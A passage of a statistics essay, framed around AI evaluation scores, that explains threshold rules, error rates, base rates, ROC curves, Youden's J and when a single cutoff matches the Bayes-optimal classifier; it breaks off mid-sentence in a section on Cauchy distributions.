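# One score threshold or the optimal classifier: separating two populations by evaluation scores

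## What does it mean to separate two populations by a score?

Many decisions involve assigning something to one of two populations based on a single number. A doctor uses a blood level to decide whether a patient is ill, and an examiner uses a mark to decide whether a candidate knows the material. People who evaluate AI systems use a score for a model, an answer or a transcript to decide whether it belongs with, say, the honest ones or the deceptive ones. The usual method is to pick a cutoff and assign whatever scores above it to one population and whatever scores below it to the other. This method is easy to explain and check, and it is sometimes, but not always, the best anyone can do with the score.

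Suppose a test has 100 questions. One group of AI models averages 40 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. A second group averages 55, with a standard deviation of 10. A new model answers 46 correctly. Which group does it come from?

Often it is impossible or undesirable to find out directly which population something belongs to, so people rely on a measurement that is easier to get. Gessaman (1966), in *Discrimination models on two probability distributions*, borrowed a list of such situations from the statistician M. G. Kendall. An anthropologist may have only bones to examine. Surgery would settle a diagnosis, but the doctor would rather not operate. A factory can learn for certain which light bulbs are defective only by destroying them.

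### What the two groups look like

The score is the single number the test gives each model. Models in the same group don't all get the same score, so each group has a score distribution, meaning the full account of how often each score turns up in it. The usual picture of a distribution is a curve, the density. The curve is high where scores crowd together and low where they are scarce, and the area under any stretch of it is the share of the group that scores in that stretch. (A 100-question test gives only whole numbers, so a smooth curve is an approximation, though a decent one here.)

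The mean is the average, and the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from it. If the scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of each group's scores fall within one standard deviation of its mean, which is 35 to 45 for the first group and 45 to 65 for the second.

The mode is the score at which the density peaks. A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to one peak and then falls. A normal curve is unimodal and symmetric, so its mode equals its mean. Real scores need not be unimodal, and their mode and mean can differ. If half the models in a group refused most of the questions and the other half answered everything, the density would have two peaks, and the mean would fall between them, at a score that hardly any model gets.

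A mean and a standard deviation don't determine a distribution's shape. All the percentages below make the strong assumption that both groups follow normal curves whose means and standard deviations we know exactly.

The difference in spread matters too. If every model in the first group had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the other questions, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 5. The second group's standard deviation of 10 is about twice what luck would give, so either its members differ in ability or each tends to get certain questions right or wrong together.

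### One cutoff, two kinds of mistake

A threshold rule assigns every score above a cutoff to one population and every other score to the other. If the cutoff is 47, a new model that scores 46 goes into the group with scores of 47 or lower.

How often does this go wrong? Call the second group the positives, since it is the one the evaluator is looking for. About 8% of the first group scores above 47, and the rule wrongly flags those models. This share is the false positive rate. About 21% of the second group scores below 47, and the rule misses them. The other 79% is the true positive rate, the share of positives that the rule catches. (Doctors call the true positive rate the sensitivity of a test, and they call the share of healthy people it correctly clears the specificity.)

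Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 45, both error rates are about 16%. At 50, the rule wrongly flags only about 2% of the first group but misses 31% of the second. No cutoff makes both rates small, because the two curves overlap.

AI safety also uses "threshold" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. Developers' safety policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous real-world ability, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A cutoff of 47 is a point on a test's scale. Somebody may choose it in the hope that models above it have the dangerous ability and models below it don't. That is a claim about two score distributions, and it can be wrong, because a model without the ability can score above the cutoff and a model with the ability can score 46.

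### Rare cases and expensive mistakes

Whether 8% and 21% are good numbers depends on two things that appear nowhere on the score sheet.

The first is the base rate, the share of all cases that are positives. Suppose only one model in ten belongs to the second group. Out of 1,000 models, the cutoff at 47 correctly flags about 79 and wrongly flags about 73, so nearly half the flags are false. It makes about 94 mistakes in total, compared with 100 from ignoring the test and assigning every model to the first group. Raising the cutoff to 50 reduces the mistakes to about 51.

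The relative harm of the two kinds of error matters just as much. Suppose the two groups are again equal in size, and missing a positive does ten times the harm of a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, a cutoff at 47 gives about 40 false alarms and 106 misses, a total harm of about 1,100 if each false alarm counts as 1. A cutoff at 40 gives 250 false alarms and 33 misses, a total of about 580, so it is the better rule even though it flags half of the first group.

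People have long overlooked base rates. In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Service, published tornado forecasts along with his success rate. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) reports that he made 934 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in April, and 917 of them (98.2%) were right. But there were only 14 tornadoes, so anyone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 920 times (98.5%). Within about a month, a letter writer to *Science*, signing as "G", complained that an ignoramus could average 95% this way.

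The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a fix later that year in a two-page note, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. His measure is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (11 out of 14) minus the share of tornado-free cases for which he forecast one (14 out of 920), which gives 0.77. The ignoramus gets 0, as he should. In Beh's reconstruction, Peirce took 0.77 to mean that Finley did as well as if an infallible witness had answered 77% of the questions and someone who knew nothing had answered the rest. But April was one of Finley's better months. Over all four of his sets of forecasts, he was right 97% of the time, but CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page of worked examples in forecast verification, gives his score on Peirce's measure as only 52%.

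The same formula appeared in medicine much later. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) sought an objective way to rate a series of partly successful tests, since an unerring test raises no statistical problem. His index, now usually called J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Beh shows that this is exactly Peirce's measure. For the cutoff at 47, J is 0.79 minus 0.08, or 0.71, and no other whole-number cutoff in the example gives a higher value.

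Anyone who picks a cutoff by maximising J implicitly chooses how much worse one mistake is than the other, and that choice changes with the base rate, as Smits (2010) pointed out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. If one model in ten is a positive, maximising J treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If half are positives, it treats them as equally bad. The evaluator might have chosen nine to one anyway, but it seems better to choose the ratio deliberately.

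### All the cutoffs at once

One way to put off the argument about costs is to look at every cutoff together. Here are five of them for the example.

| Cutoff | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 93% |
| 45 | 16% | 84% |
| 47 | 8% | 79% |
| 50 | 2% | 69% |
| 55 | 0.1% | 50% |

The ROC curve plots the right-hand column against the middle one for every possible cutoff. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cutoff is so high that the rule flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A worthless test gives the diagonal between those corners. According to Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, J is largest at the cutoff where the curve is highest above the diagonal.

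*Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, an introduction for people who work with diagnostic tests, argues against quoting sensitivity and specificity alone, because both depend on an arbitrary choice of cutoff as well as on the test. Drawing the whole curve shows how they change as the cutoff moves.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number, from 0.5 for a worthless test to 1 for a perfect one. It is the chance that a model drawn at random from the second group scores higher than one drawn at random from the first. In the example, the AUC is about 0.91.

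A high AUC, such as 0.91, is easy to overinterpret. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be 0.91 even when nearly half the flags are false. It also averages over cutoffs that no one would use. More fundamentally, every point on the ROC curve comes from a threshold rule, so neither the curve nor the area under it can show whether a different kind of rule would do better than a cutoff.

### What else could one do with a score?

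Psychologists adopted this framework to study perception and called it signal detection theory. Landy (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory*, uses the example of a doctor looking for a tumour in a scan. The scan gives the doctor an impression of some strength, and the doctor says "yes" when that strength passes a criterion, or cutoff. When the two groups are equally common and the two mistakes equally bad, a single criterion is the best rule if the two densities have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape. Landy notes that, in general, the best rule can need several cutoffs.

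The two groups of models don't meet that condition, because one curve is twice as wide as the other. Any sensible threshold rule puts a model that scores 20 out of 100 in the first group, since 20 is further below the second group's mean of 55 than the first group's mean of 40. But 20 is four standard deviations below the first group's mean and only three and a half below the second's. Under the normal curves, such a score is more likely to come from the second group, the better one. Scores that low are very rare in either group, so the error may not matter much here. Still, a cutoff low enough to correct it would misclassify almost all of the first group.

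A test with 100 questions has 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100. There are 202 threshold rules for dividing these scores between two groups, counting both directions. If any score may go to either group, there are 2 to the power of 101 rules, or roughly 2.5 × 10^30. Most are absurd, like sending the odd scores to one group and the even scores to the other, but some send both very low and very high scores to the same group, which may well be sensible.

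An evaluator can also leave some cases undecided. Gessaman studied rules that do this while keeping both error rates under fixed limits. Suppose the evaluator wants at most 5% of each group to be misclassified. No single cutoff in the example achieves this, but the evaluator can do it with two cutoffs, by assigning scores below about 38.6 to the first group and scores above about 48.2 to the second, and leaving those in between undecided. More than half of the first group and about a fifth of the second are then left unclassified.

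By the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians had studied two versions of the problem in which everyone must be assigned to a population. Gessaman credits B. L. Welch with completely solving, in 1939, the version where both distributions are known. The best rule in that case, the Bayes-optimal classifier, compares how probable a score is in each population, and this comparison determines how many cutoffs to use and where to put them. David Stoller's 1954 paper, *Univariate Two-Population Distribution-Free Discrimination*, addressed the version where the shapes of both distributions are unknown and only scored examples from each population are available. Stoller used a single cutoff, chosen to make the fewest mistakes on those examples.

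Most people use Stoller's kind of rule, a single cutoff. Even the best cutoff can't make fewer mistakes on average than the optimal classifier, because the optimal classifier is the best of all possible rules, including single cutoffs. An evaluator who uses a cutoff may therefore make more mistakes than necessary.

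## How much can one threshold lose to the best possible rule?

To count the unnecessary mistakes that a cutoff makes, an evaluator first has to find the best rule. There are 2^101 possible rules, but finding the best one is easy because each score can be settled separately. How the evaluator classifies models that score 46 has no effect on the mistakes made about models that score 60.

### One score at a time

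If we draw 500 models from each of the two groups above, about 19 from the first group and 13 from the second will answer exactly 46 questions correctly. Putting all of these models in the first group misclassifies about 13, while putting them all in the second misclassifies about 19. So the evaluator should put a model that scores 46 in the first group, though the chance that it belongs there is only about 59%.

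The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write f₁(x) for the density of the positives at score x, f₀(x) for the density of the negatives, and p for the base rate. Suppose a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm A. Clearing everyone who scores x then does harm in proportion to M·p·f₁(x), and flagging them does harm in proportion to A·(1 − p)·f₀(x). Flagging is the better choice when the first quantity is larger, which means when

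f₁(x) / f₀(x) > A(1 − p) / (M·p).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the score is among positives as among negatives. At a score of 46, it is about 0.69. The right side is the same constant for every score. The Bayes-optimal classifier only compares the likelihood ratio with this constant.

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), prove that when both kinds of mistake count equally, no other rule using the same observation makes fewer mistakes on average. They apply the argument above at every score and add up the results. Hoel and Peterson, in *A Solution to the Problem of Optimum Classification* (1949), had already solved the problem for any number of populations with known distributions and proportions.

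The best rule puts its cutoff on the likelihood ratio, not on the score. In the example, the likelihood ratio is lowest at a score of 35, where it is about 0.11, and rises in both directions. It reaches 1 at two scores, 22.9 and 47.1. When the groups are equal in size and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule assigns models below 22.9 or above 47.1 to the second group. Any two normal curves with different standard deviations cross twice, and *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo, 2026) gives a formula for the two points.

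### Costs and base rates move the cutoffs

Changing the base rate or the costs changes only the constant. Here is the effect on the example.

| Share of positives | Harm of a miss, if a false alarm counts as 1 | Constant | Scores that the best rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 1 | Below 22.9 or above 47.1 |
| One in ten | 1 | 9 | Below 17.9 or above 52.1 |
| Half | 5 | 0.2 | Below 28.8 or above 41.2 |
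| Half | 10 | 0.1 | All of them |

When positives are rare, the evaluator needs stronger evidence before flagging a model. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 52.1 reduces mistakes from 51 to about 46 per 1,000 models.

In the last row, where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every model does a harm of 500 per 1,000 models, which is less than even the cutoff at 40 does. A model with the most reassuring score, 35, still has about a 10% chance of belonging to the second group, which is just enough to justify flagging it. The evaluator would therefore flag a model whatever its score, so there is no reason to run the test.

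Many people never choose a constant and instead use accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, which treats the two mistakes as equally harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They point out that using accuracy to judge a tool for criminal sentencing equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

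The choice is simpler if the score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 are positives. A single cutoff is then best however harmful each kind of error is, and Flores and colleagues show that it should equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 0.1. Most raw scores, including the number of questions a model gets right, aren't calibrated in this sense.

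How people choose the cutoff can determine which of two scores looks better. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree. The naive Bayes model ranked the cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, but its scores were poor as probabilities. They then averaged each model's loss over all possible cost ratios. With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, the decision tree won, with a loss of 0.375 against 0.510. When they kept the same models but let the share of flagged cases follow the costs, the naive Bayes model won, with a loss of 0.188 against 0.248.

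### A limit on false positives

Sometimes nobody is willing to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, but everyone can agree on a limit, such as flagging at most 5% of the negatives. The evaluator then wants to catch as many positives as possible within that limit.

Flagging score x adds f₀(x) to the false positive rate and catches f₁(x) of the positives, so the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures the positives caught per unit of false positive rate. The evaluator should flag the scores with the highest likelihood ratio first and continue in descending order until the false positive rate reaches its limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that no rule with the same or a lower false positive rate catches more positives, a result now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

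The budget can allow flagging some, but not all, of the people with a given score. If flagging everyone with a 48 would exceed the budget and flagging none of them would leave some of it unused, the evaluator can flag a random fraction of them.

Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, show that no rule beats a cutoff on the probability that a case is positive, possibly with a coin toss for cases exactly at the cutoff. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the rates of true and false positives and negatives and never gets worse when a mistake is corrected. The probability that a case is positive rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, so people who disagree about goals can still agree on how to rank the scores and differ only on where to put the cutoff.

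### Two distances between populations

How much worse is one cutoff on the raw score? Assume from here on that the groups are equally common and the mistakes equally bad, unless stated otherwise. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of the negatives and of the positives that score t or lower. These are the cumulative distributions. A rule that flags everything above t wrongly flags 1 − F₀(t) of the negatives and misses F₁(t) of the positives, so its error is

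½(1 − F₀(t)) + ½F₁(t) = ½ − ½(F₀(t) − F₁(t)).

The best cutoff is where the gap between the two cumulative distributions is largest. Only the size of the gap matters, because if low scores indicate positives, the evaluator can flag everything below the cutoff instead. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, so the best single threshold has an error of (1 − KS)/2. For other base rates, Devroye and colleagues give the error as ½ minus the largest value of |p·F₁(t) − (1 − p)·F₀(t) − p + ½|.

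At each score, the optimal classifier misclassifies whichever population is rarer there. Its error is half the area of overlap under the two density curves. Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues use this area, called the overlap coefficient, to measure how well a blood test separates patients from healthy people. The total variation distance (TV) is one minus the overlap, so the optimal error is (1 − TV)/2.

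TV has a second definition that makes it easier to compare with KS. It is the largest difference in probability that the two populations give to any set of scores. The set with the largest difference contains exactly the scores where f₁ is higher than f₀, which are the ones the optimal classifier flags. (Readers who look up the book by Devroye and colleagues should know that their total variation is twice this number.)

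Subtracting one error from the other gives the excess error of the best single threshold:

excess error = (TV − KS)/2.

Both distances are the largest difference in probability over some collection of sets, as *Approximation Theorems Related to the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2010) makes explicit. For KS, the collection contains only half-lines, sets of the form "every score up to t". For TV, it contains every measurable set, including sets with holes and separate pieces. Because TV's collection includes all the half-lines, KS never exceeds TV, and the excess error is never negative.

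Other distances lie between KS and TV. One can allow any set made of at most k intervals, which corresponds to allowing more cutoffs. *Testing Closeness of Multivariate Distributions via Ramsey Theory* (2023) describes a distance of this kind that is stronger than KS and, under mild assumptions, approaches TV as k grows.

In the example, KS is 0.7074 and TV is 0.7078. The best single cutoff has an error of 14.63%, compared with 14.61% for the optimal classifier. The second cutoff, at 22.9, prevents about two mistakes in every 10,000 models, which hardly justifies having to explain it.

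The loss is this small because the two rules disagree only about scores below 22.9, and very few models score that low, about 0.07% of the second group and 0.03% of the first. Devroye and colleagues show that the excess error of any rule is a sum over the scores where it disagrees with the optimal classifier. Each score contributes its frequency multiplied by the difference between the two populations' probabilities at that score. A threshold can therefore lose much only if a large share of cases have scores that clearly favour one population but fall on the side assigned to the other.

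The result also depends on how bad each type of error is. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm per 1,000 models is about 412 with the best single cutoff and about 407 with the best rule. The difference is still small, but as a share of the total harm it is about ten times as large as when the two errors are equally bad.

### Two populations that one cutoff can't separate

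Now suppose one population's scores are spread evenly over the middle third of the scale, and the other's over the two outer thirds. Some medical measurements are roughly like this. For example, both too little and too much thyroid hormone are signs of illness.

Two cutoffs separate these populations perfectly. A single cutoff works best at an edge of the middle third, where it classifies all of the middle population correctly but only half of the outer population. KS is ½ and TV is 1, so the error is 25% with one cutoff and zero with two.

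The example comes from Devroye and colleagues, who make the outer population about twice as common as the middle one. In their version, assigning everyone to the outer population without looking at the score is wrong about a third of the time, and no cutoff improves on that. But they prove that when the two populations are equally common, some cutoff beats a coin toss whenever the two score distributions differ in any way.

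The same problem can occur when both populations have a single peak, unlike the outer population here, which has a gap in the middle. For example, both could follow normal curves with the same mean, with one much wider than the other.

| Ratio of the standard deviations | Error of the best single cutoff | Error of the optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 34% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 26% | 1.3% |
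| 1,000 | 25% | 0.2% |

The optimal classifier assigns a narrow band around the mean to the narrow population and everything else to the wide one. A single cutoff just above the band classifies nearly all of the narrow population correctly, but it misclassifies the lower half of the wide population. Making the wide population wider doesn't help, because half of it always remains below the cutoff.

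A limit on false positives can widen the gap between one cutoff and the best rule. In the row with a ratio of 10, if the wide population is the positives and the evaluator may flag 5% of the negatives, one cutoff catches about 43% of the positives, while two cutoffs, one on each side of the mean, catch about 84%.

If the density curves cross only twice, a single cutoff can lose at most 25 percentage points to the best possible rule. The proof tracks the gap F₁(t) − F₀(t) as t increases. The gap starts and ends at zero, changes direction only where the densities cross, and is never further than KS from zero. With k crossings, its path has k + 1 segments. The gap changes by at most KS in the first and last segments and by at most twice KS in each segment between them, so its total movement is at most 2k times KS. This total is also exactly twice TV, so TV is at most k times KS. With two crossings,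 KS is therefore at least half of TV, and the excess error is at most a quarter. With one crossing, which the next section covers, KS equals TV and the threshold loses nothing.

With more crossings, a single threshold can lose more, up to nearly 50 percentage points. If one population gets only even scores from 0 to 100 and the other only odd ones, with each population's possible scores equally likely, the best threshold is wrong 49% of the time and the optimal classifier is never wrong. No sensible test produces scores like these, but the example shows that the formula itself doesn't prevent a threshold from losing this much.

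With three ordered populations, evaluators usually use two cutoffs, and the same kind of loss appears. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (2025) gives an example in which the best pair of cutoffs scores 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3 and the best possible rule scores 2.25. If the three groups are the same size, the cutoffs put 73% of cases in the right group and the best possible rule puts 75% there.

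### The loss on a ROC curve

Youden's J, the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, also equals F₀(t) − F₁(t). If high scores indicate positives, the curve's greatest height above the diagonal is therefore KS.

Moving a cutoff along the likelihood ratio instead of the score traces the optimal classifier's ROC curve. The greatest height of this curve above the diagonal is TV. The excess error of the best single score threshold is half the difference between TV and the greatest height of the score's ROC curve above the diagonal.

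For the population in the outer thirds, the ordinary ROC curve goes straight up the left edge to a true positive rate of 50%, runs flat to the right edge, and then goes straight up. Its greatest height above the diagonal is ½. The area under it (AUC) is also ½, the same as for random guessing. Yet the score separates the two populations perfectly, so the optimal classifier's curve goes through the top left corner.

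The slope of the ROC curve at score x is the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), because lowering the cutoff slightly past x raises the true positive rate in proportion to f₁(x) and the false positive rate in proportion to f₀(x). Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, use this to prove that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises.

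Thresholds are optimal for all costs and base rates exactly when the ROC curve is concave. The best rule flags the scores whose likelihood ratio, positives to negatives, exceeds a constant set by the costs and base rate. If the curve is concave, these are always the scores above some cutoff. If it isn't, some score has a higher likelihood ratio than another score that is higher on the scale. For any constant between those two ratios, the best rule flags the lower score and clears the higher one, so no rule that flags every score above a cutoff can match it.

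The example with the two groups of models fails this standard. Gneiting and Vogel note that two normal curves give a concave ROC curve only if their standard deviations are equal. They also quote other researchers who call it "irrational" to use a score with a non-concave curve directly, and "unethical" in medicine. That seems too harsh as a general rule. The criticism is fair for the outer thirds, but for the two groups of models it would mean rejecting a cutoff over two mistakes in 10,000. A dent in the curve shows that some evaluator could do better, but whether the improvement matters depends on the dent's size and position.

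A common repair is to replace the curve with its concave hull, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. An evaluator can reach the points on the hull by choosing at random between two cutoffs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) suggests the hull for data in which each observation is already a likelihood ratio. The true curve is then concave, so any dent is due to sampling error. When the populations themselves produce the dent, the hull isn't enough. For the outer thirds, the hull is a straight line from the top of the first climb to the top right corner. Its greatest height above the diagonal is still ½, so choosing at random between cutoffs leaves the error at 25%, which a rule that uses two cutoffs together would reduce to zero.

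### The best use of the score, or of everything observed

A test can have an excess error near zero and still not be good. In the example with the two groups of models, the best cutoff is almost as good as the best possible rule, but it is still wrong about 15% of the time. "Optimal" here means the best possible using only the score.

The evaluator usually sees more than that. A total score of 46 leaves out which 46 questions the model got right. Suppose every model in the second group answers question 37 correctly and no model in the first group does. That one answer would identify the group every time, even though the totals overlap. Devroye and colleagues prove that replacing the full observation with any function of it, such as a total, can never reduce the optimal error, but it can increase it.

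They illustrate this with an invented student who passes a course if three numbers add up to less than 7. The numbers are hours of television, beers per day, and a quantity for laziness and other troubles that nobody can measure. Someone who knew all three could always predict the result correctly. The best rule that uses television and beer is wrong 2.0% of the time, the best rule that uses only television 2.2%, and the best guess without any information 3.0%. The best rule that uses only the sum of television and beer has the same error rate as the best rule that uses both numbers, so summarizing measurements does not always increase the error.

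A single cutoff on the likelihood ratio of the complete observation is always as good as any other rule based on that observation. *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard* (2024) applies this idea to a weighted sum of several blood measurements from each patient. It cites Neyman and Pearson for the claim that, with the right weights, no other combination has a higher ROC curve at any point. That is true only if the likelihood ratio rises with some weighted sum of the measurements, which is an assumption about the disease.

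Computing the full likelihood ratio for a 100-question test would require knowing how often each of the 2^100 possible patterns of right and wrong answers occurs in each group. No one could collect enough models to estimate these frequencies, so evaluators use a total or a weighted sum and accept the loss of information.

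## When is one threshold exactly the best rule?

The two groups of models need a second cutoff because their density curves cross twice, at 22.9 and 47.1. A single threshold is optimal if the weighted densities M·p·f₁(x) and A·(1 − p)·f₀(x) cross only once, with the positives' curve higher to the right, because the best rule then flags everything above the crossing. A single threshold is also optimal if the weighted densities never cross, because the best rule then flags everything or nothing, and a cutoff beyond one end of the scale does the same.

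### A condition that covers every cost and base rate

Changing the base rate or the penalty for each kind of error raises one weighted curve relative to the other, so curves that cross once for one evaluator may cross twice for another. Every evaluator's best rule is a single threshold if the ROC curve is concave or, equivalently, if the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) never falls as the score rises, a property called a monotone likelihood ratio.

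Karlin and Rubin (1956) proved a much more general result in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*. It covers a family of distributions ordered by an unknown quantity, such as a model's true ability, and allows more than two options, such as releasing a model, restricting it or withholding it. If the likelihood ratio between any two members of the family is monotone, the evaluator can divide the score scale into consecutive intervals, one for each option. For a broad class of losses, given any other procedure, some rule of this kind does at least as well at every level of true ability. Normal distributions that differ only in their mean satisfy the monotonicity condition, as do the binomial and Poisson distributions.

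This means an evaluator can sometimes choose the best cutoff without knowing how able the positives are. Suppose each model has a fixed chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of its other answers, and the evaluator wants to flag at most 5% of the models whose chance is 40% or lower. Flagging scores of 49 and above flags 4.2% of the models at exactly 40%, and fewer of the weaker ones. This rule catches about 24% of the models whose chance is 45% and about 90% of those whose chance is 55%. Lehmann (1959) proves in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* that no other rule with the same false positive rate at 40% catches more of either group. A threshold is still enough when the harm of a mistake varies with ability, as long as flagging is the better choice above some level of ability and the worse choice below it.

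Lehmann calls the monotone likelihood ratio assumption "quite restrictive". It is stronger than saying that positives tend to score higher. If the ratio is monotone, a larger share of positives than of negatives scores above any given cutoff. But this can also be true in populations where the ratio isn't monotone and a very high score is hardly any evidence of being a positive.

### Two equal bell curves

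The simplest case is two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and different means, μ₀ for the negatives and μ₁ for the positives. Dividing one density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) · (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2).

The squared terms cancel because the standard deviations are equal, so the log-likelihood ratio is a straight line in x. If μ₁ is higher than μ₀, the line rises, so the likelihood ratio is monotone. The line crosses zero at the midpoint between the means, which is the best cutoff when the groups are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

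Let d be the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations. Each mean is then d/2 standard deviations from the cutoff, and the rule correctly classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of each group, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Gap d | Accuracy Φ(d/2) | Mistakes per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 460 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 309 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 159 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 67 |
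| 4 | 97.7% | 23 |

No rule using the same score can beat these figures. With a gap of one standard deviation between the populations, the best threshold still misclassifies almost a third of the cases.

People often mistake a reliable difference in means for good separation. In *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, Franz and von Luxburg (2014) reanalysed an experiment by ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney. Participants sorted words like "honest" and "deceitful" after a hidden picture of a liar or a truth-teller flashed up. They were on average 4.4 milliseconds faster when the word matched the picture. The difference was statistically significant, and ten Brinke and her colleagues took it as a sign of accurate unconscious lie detection. But the standard deviation of a single participant's reaction times across trials was 146.5 milliseconds, so d was only 0.03. The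 formula then predicts an accuracy of 50.6%, and Franz and von Luxburg found 50.6% when they set each participant's cutoff at the median reaction time. Even choosing the best cutoff for each participant after seeing the answers gave only 53.7%.

When two equally common groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, the best cutoff is the midpoint between their means, which is also the median of all the scores together. If the means are d standard deviations apart, a share Φ(d/2) of one group and 1 − Φ(d/2) of the other lie below the midpoint, which averages to exactly half. An evaluator who trusts these assumptions can therefore use the median as the cutoff without knowing which group any of the scores came from.

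Franz and von Luxburg prove the same for lognormal scores, meaning scores whose logarithms follow a normal curve, if the logarithms have equal standard deviations in the two groups. The result holds because taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores and the likelihood ratio of each case. Any other transformation that keeps the order does the same, so one threshold is also the best rule for skewed scores if some such transformation turns both groups into normal curves with equal standard deviations.

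When the groups differ in size or one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the cutoff moves away from the midpoint. Landy derives the size of the shift as log(A(1 − p)/(M·p))/d standard deviations. Suppose d is 2, one case in ten is a positive and the mistakes are equally bad. The cutoff moves up by log(9)/2, or 1.1 standard deviations, which puts it just above the positives' own mean. The best rule then misses 54% of the positives, but it makes only 70 mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with 159 for the midpoint and 100 for flagging no one. If d is 0.2, the same base rate moves the cutoff by 11 standard deviations, and the best rule in effect never flags anyone.

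Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the base rate and the relative severity of the two errors each shift the cutoff by a separate amount. If one case in ten is a positive but a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two shifts cancel and the cutoff is at the midpoint. Landy notes that people making such judgements don't combine the two effects this neatly.

### Any single peak, moved sideways

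If the groups are equally common and the mistakes equally bad, one threshold is the best rule whenever both groups have the same single-peaked density g, normal or not, with the positives' density shifted to the right by some distance Δ, so that f₀(x) = g(x) and f₁(x) = g(x − Δ). The proof divides the scale into three parts.

To the left of both peaks, g is still rising, and the positives' curve repeats the heights that the negatives' curve had a distance Δ earlier. It is therefore never the higher of the two. To the right of both peaks, g is falling, and the positives' curve repeats earlier heights that were at least as high, so it is never the lower one. Between the peaks, the negatives' curve falls while the positives' curve rises, so they can cross only once. (They may coincide over a stretch, but there it makes no difference which group the evaluator picks.)

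Landy's condition also requires the shape to be symmetric, but this proof doesn't use symmetry. With a skewed shape, there is still only one crossing, though it is usually not at the midpoint.

The proof relies on the equal weights. If the negatives' curve has twice the weight, it may again be the higher one far to the right of both peaks, depending on how g behaves in its tails.

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, one whose graph never bends upwards. The tails of such a density fall at least as fast as an exponential curve. If g is log-concave, moving it sideways gives a monotone likelihood ratio, and one threshold is best for any weights. To see why, write the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x as

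log g(x − Δ) − log g(x).

This is the drop in log g from x − Δ to x. A concave curve drops at least as much over an interval of the same length further to the right, so the likelihood ratio never decreases as x increases.

Lehmann shows that the converse holds for densities that are positive everywhere. If the shift Δ is half the distance between two points a < b, and m is their midpoint, then the likelihood ratio is g(a)/g(m) at m and g(m)/g(b) at b. If the ratio is monotone, the first value can't exceed the second, so g(m)² is at least g(a)·g(b). This means that log g at the midpoint of any interval is at least the average of its values at the two ends, which for any density implies that log g is concave. So if a density isn't log-concave, there is some shift and some set of costs for which one threshold isn't the best rule.

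Besides the normal distribution, Lehmann names the logistic and the double exponential as log-concave. The double exponential has density ½e^(−|x|), which falls exponentially on both sides of its peak. If positives and negatives both follow this distribution, with the positives' peak 2 units higher, the likelihood ratio rises between the peaks but stays at e², about 7.4, everywhere above the positives' peak. A score far above that peak is thus no stronger evidence than a score at the peak. If only one case in ten is a positive and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, flagging requires a ratio above 9, which no score reaches. The best rule therefore flags nothing, which is still a threshold rule with its cutoff above every possible score.

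### When very high scores stop being evidence

The Cauchy distribution has a single, symmetric peak like the normal curve, but its tails fall so slowly that it has no mean or standard deviation. Lehmann uses it as the example of a shape that, moved sideways, gives higher scores without a monotone likelihood ratio. Let the negatives' peak be at 0 and the positives' at 2, with half of each group within a distance of 1 from its peak. The likelihood ratio is

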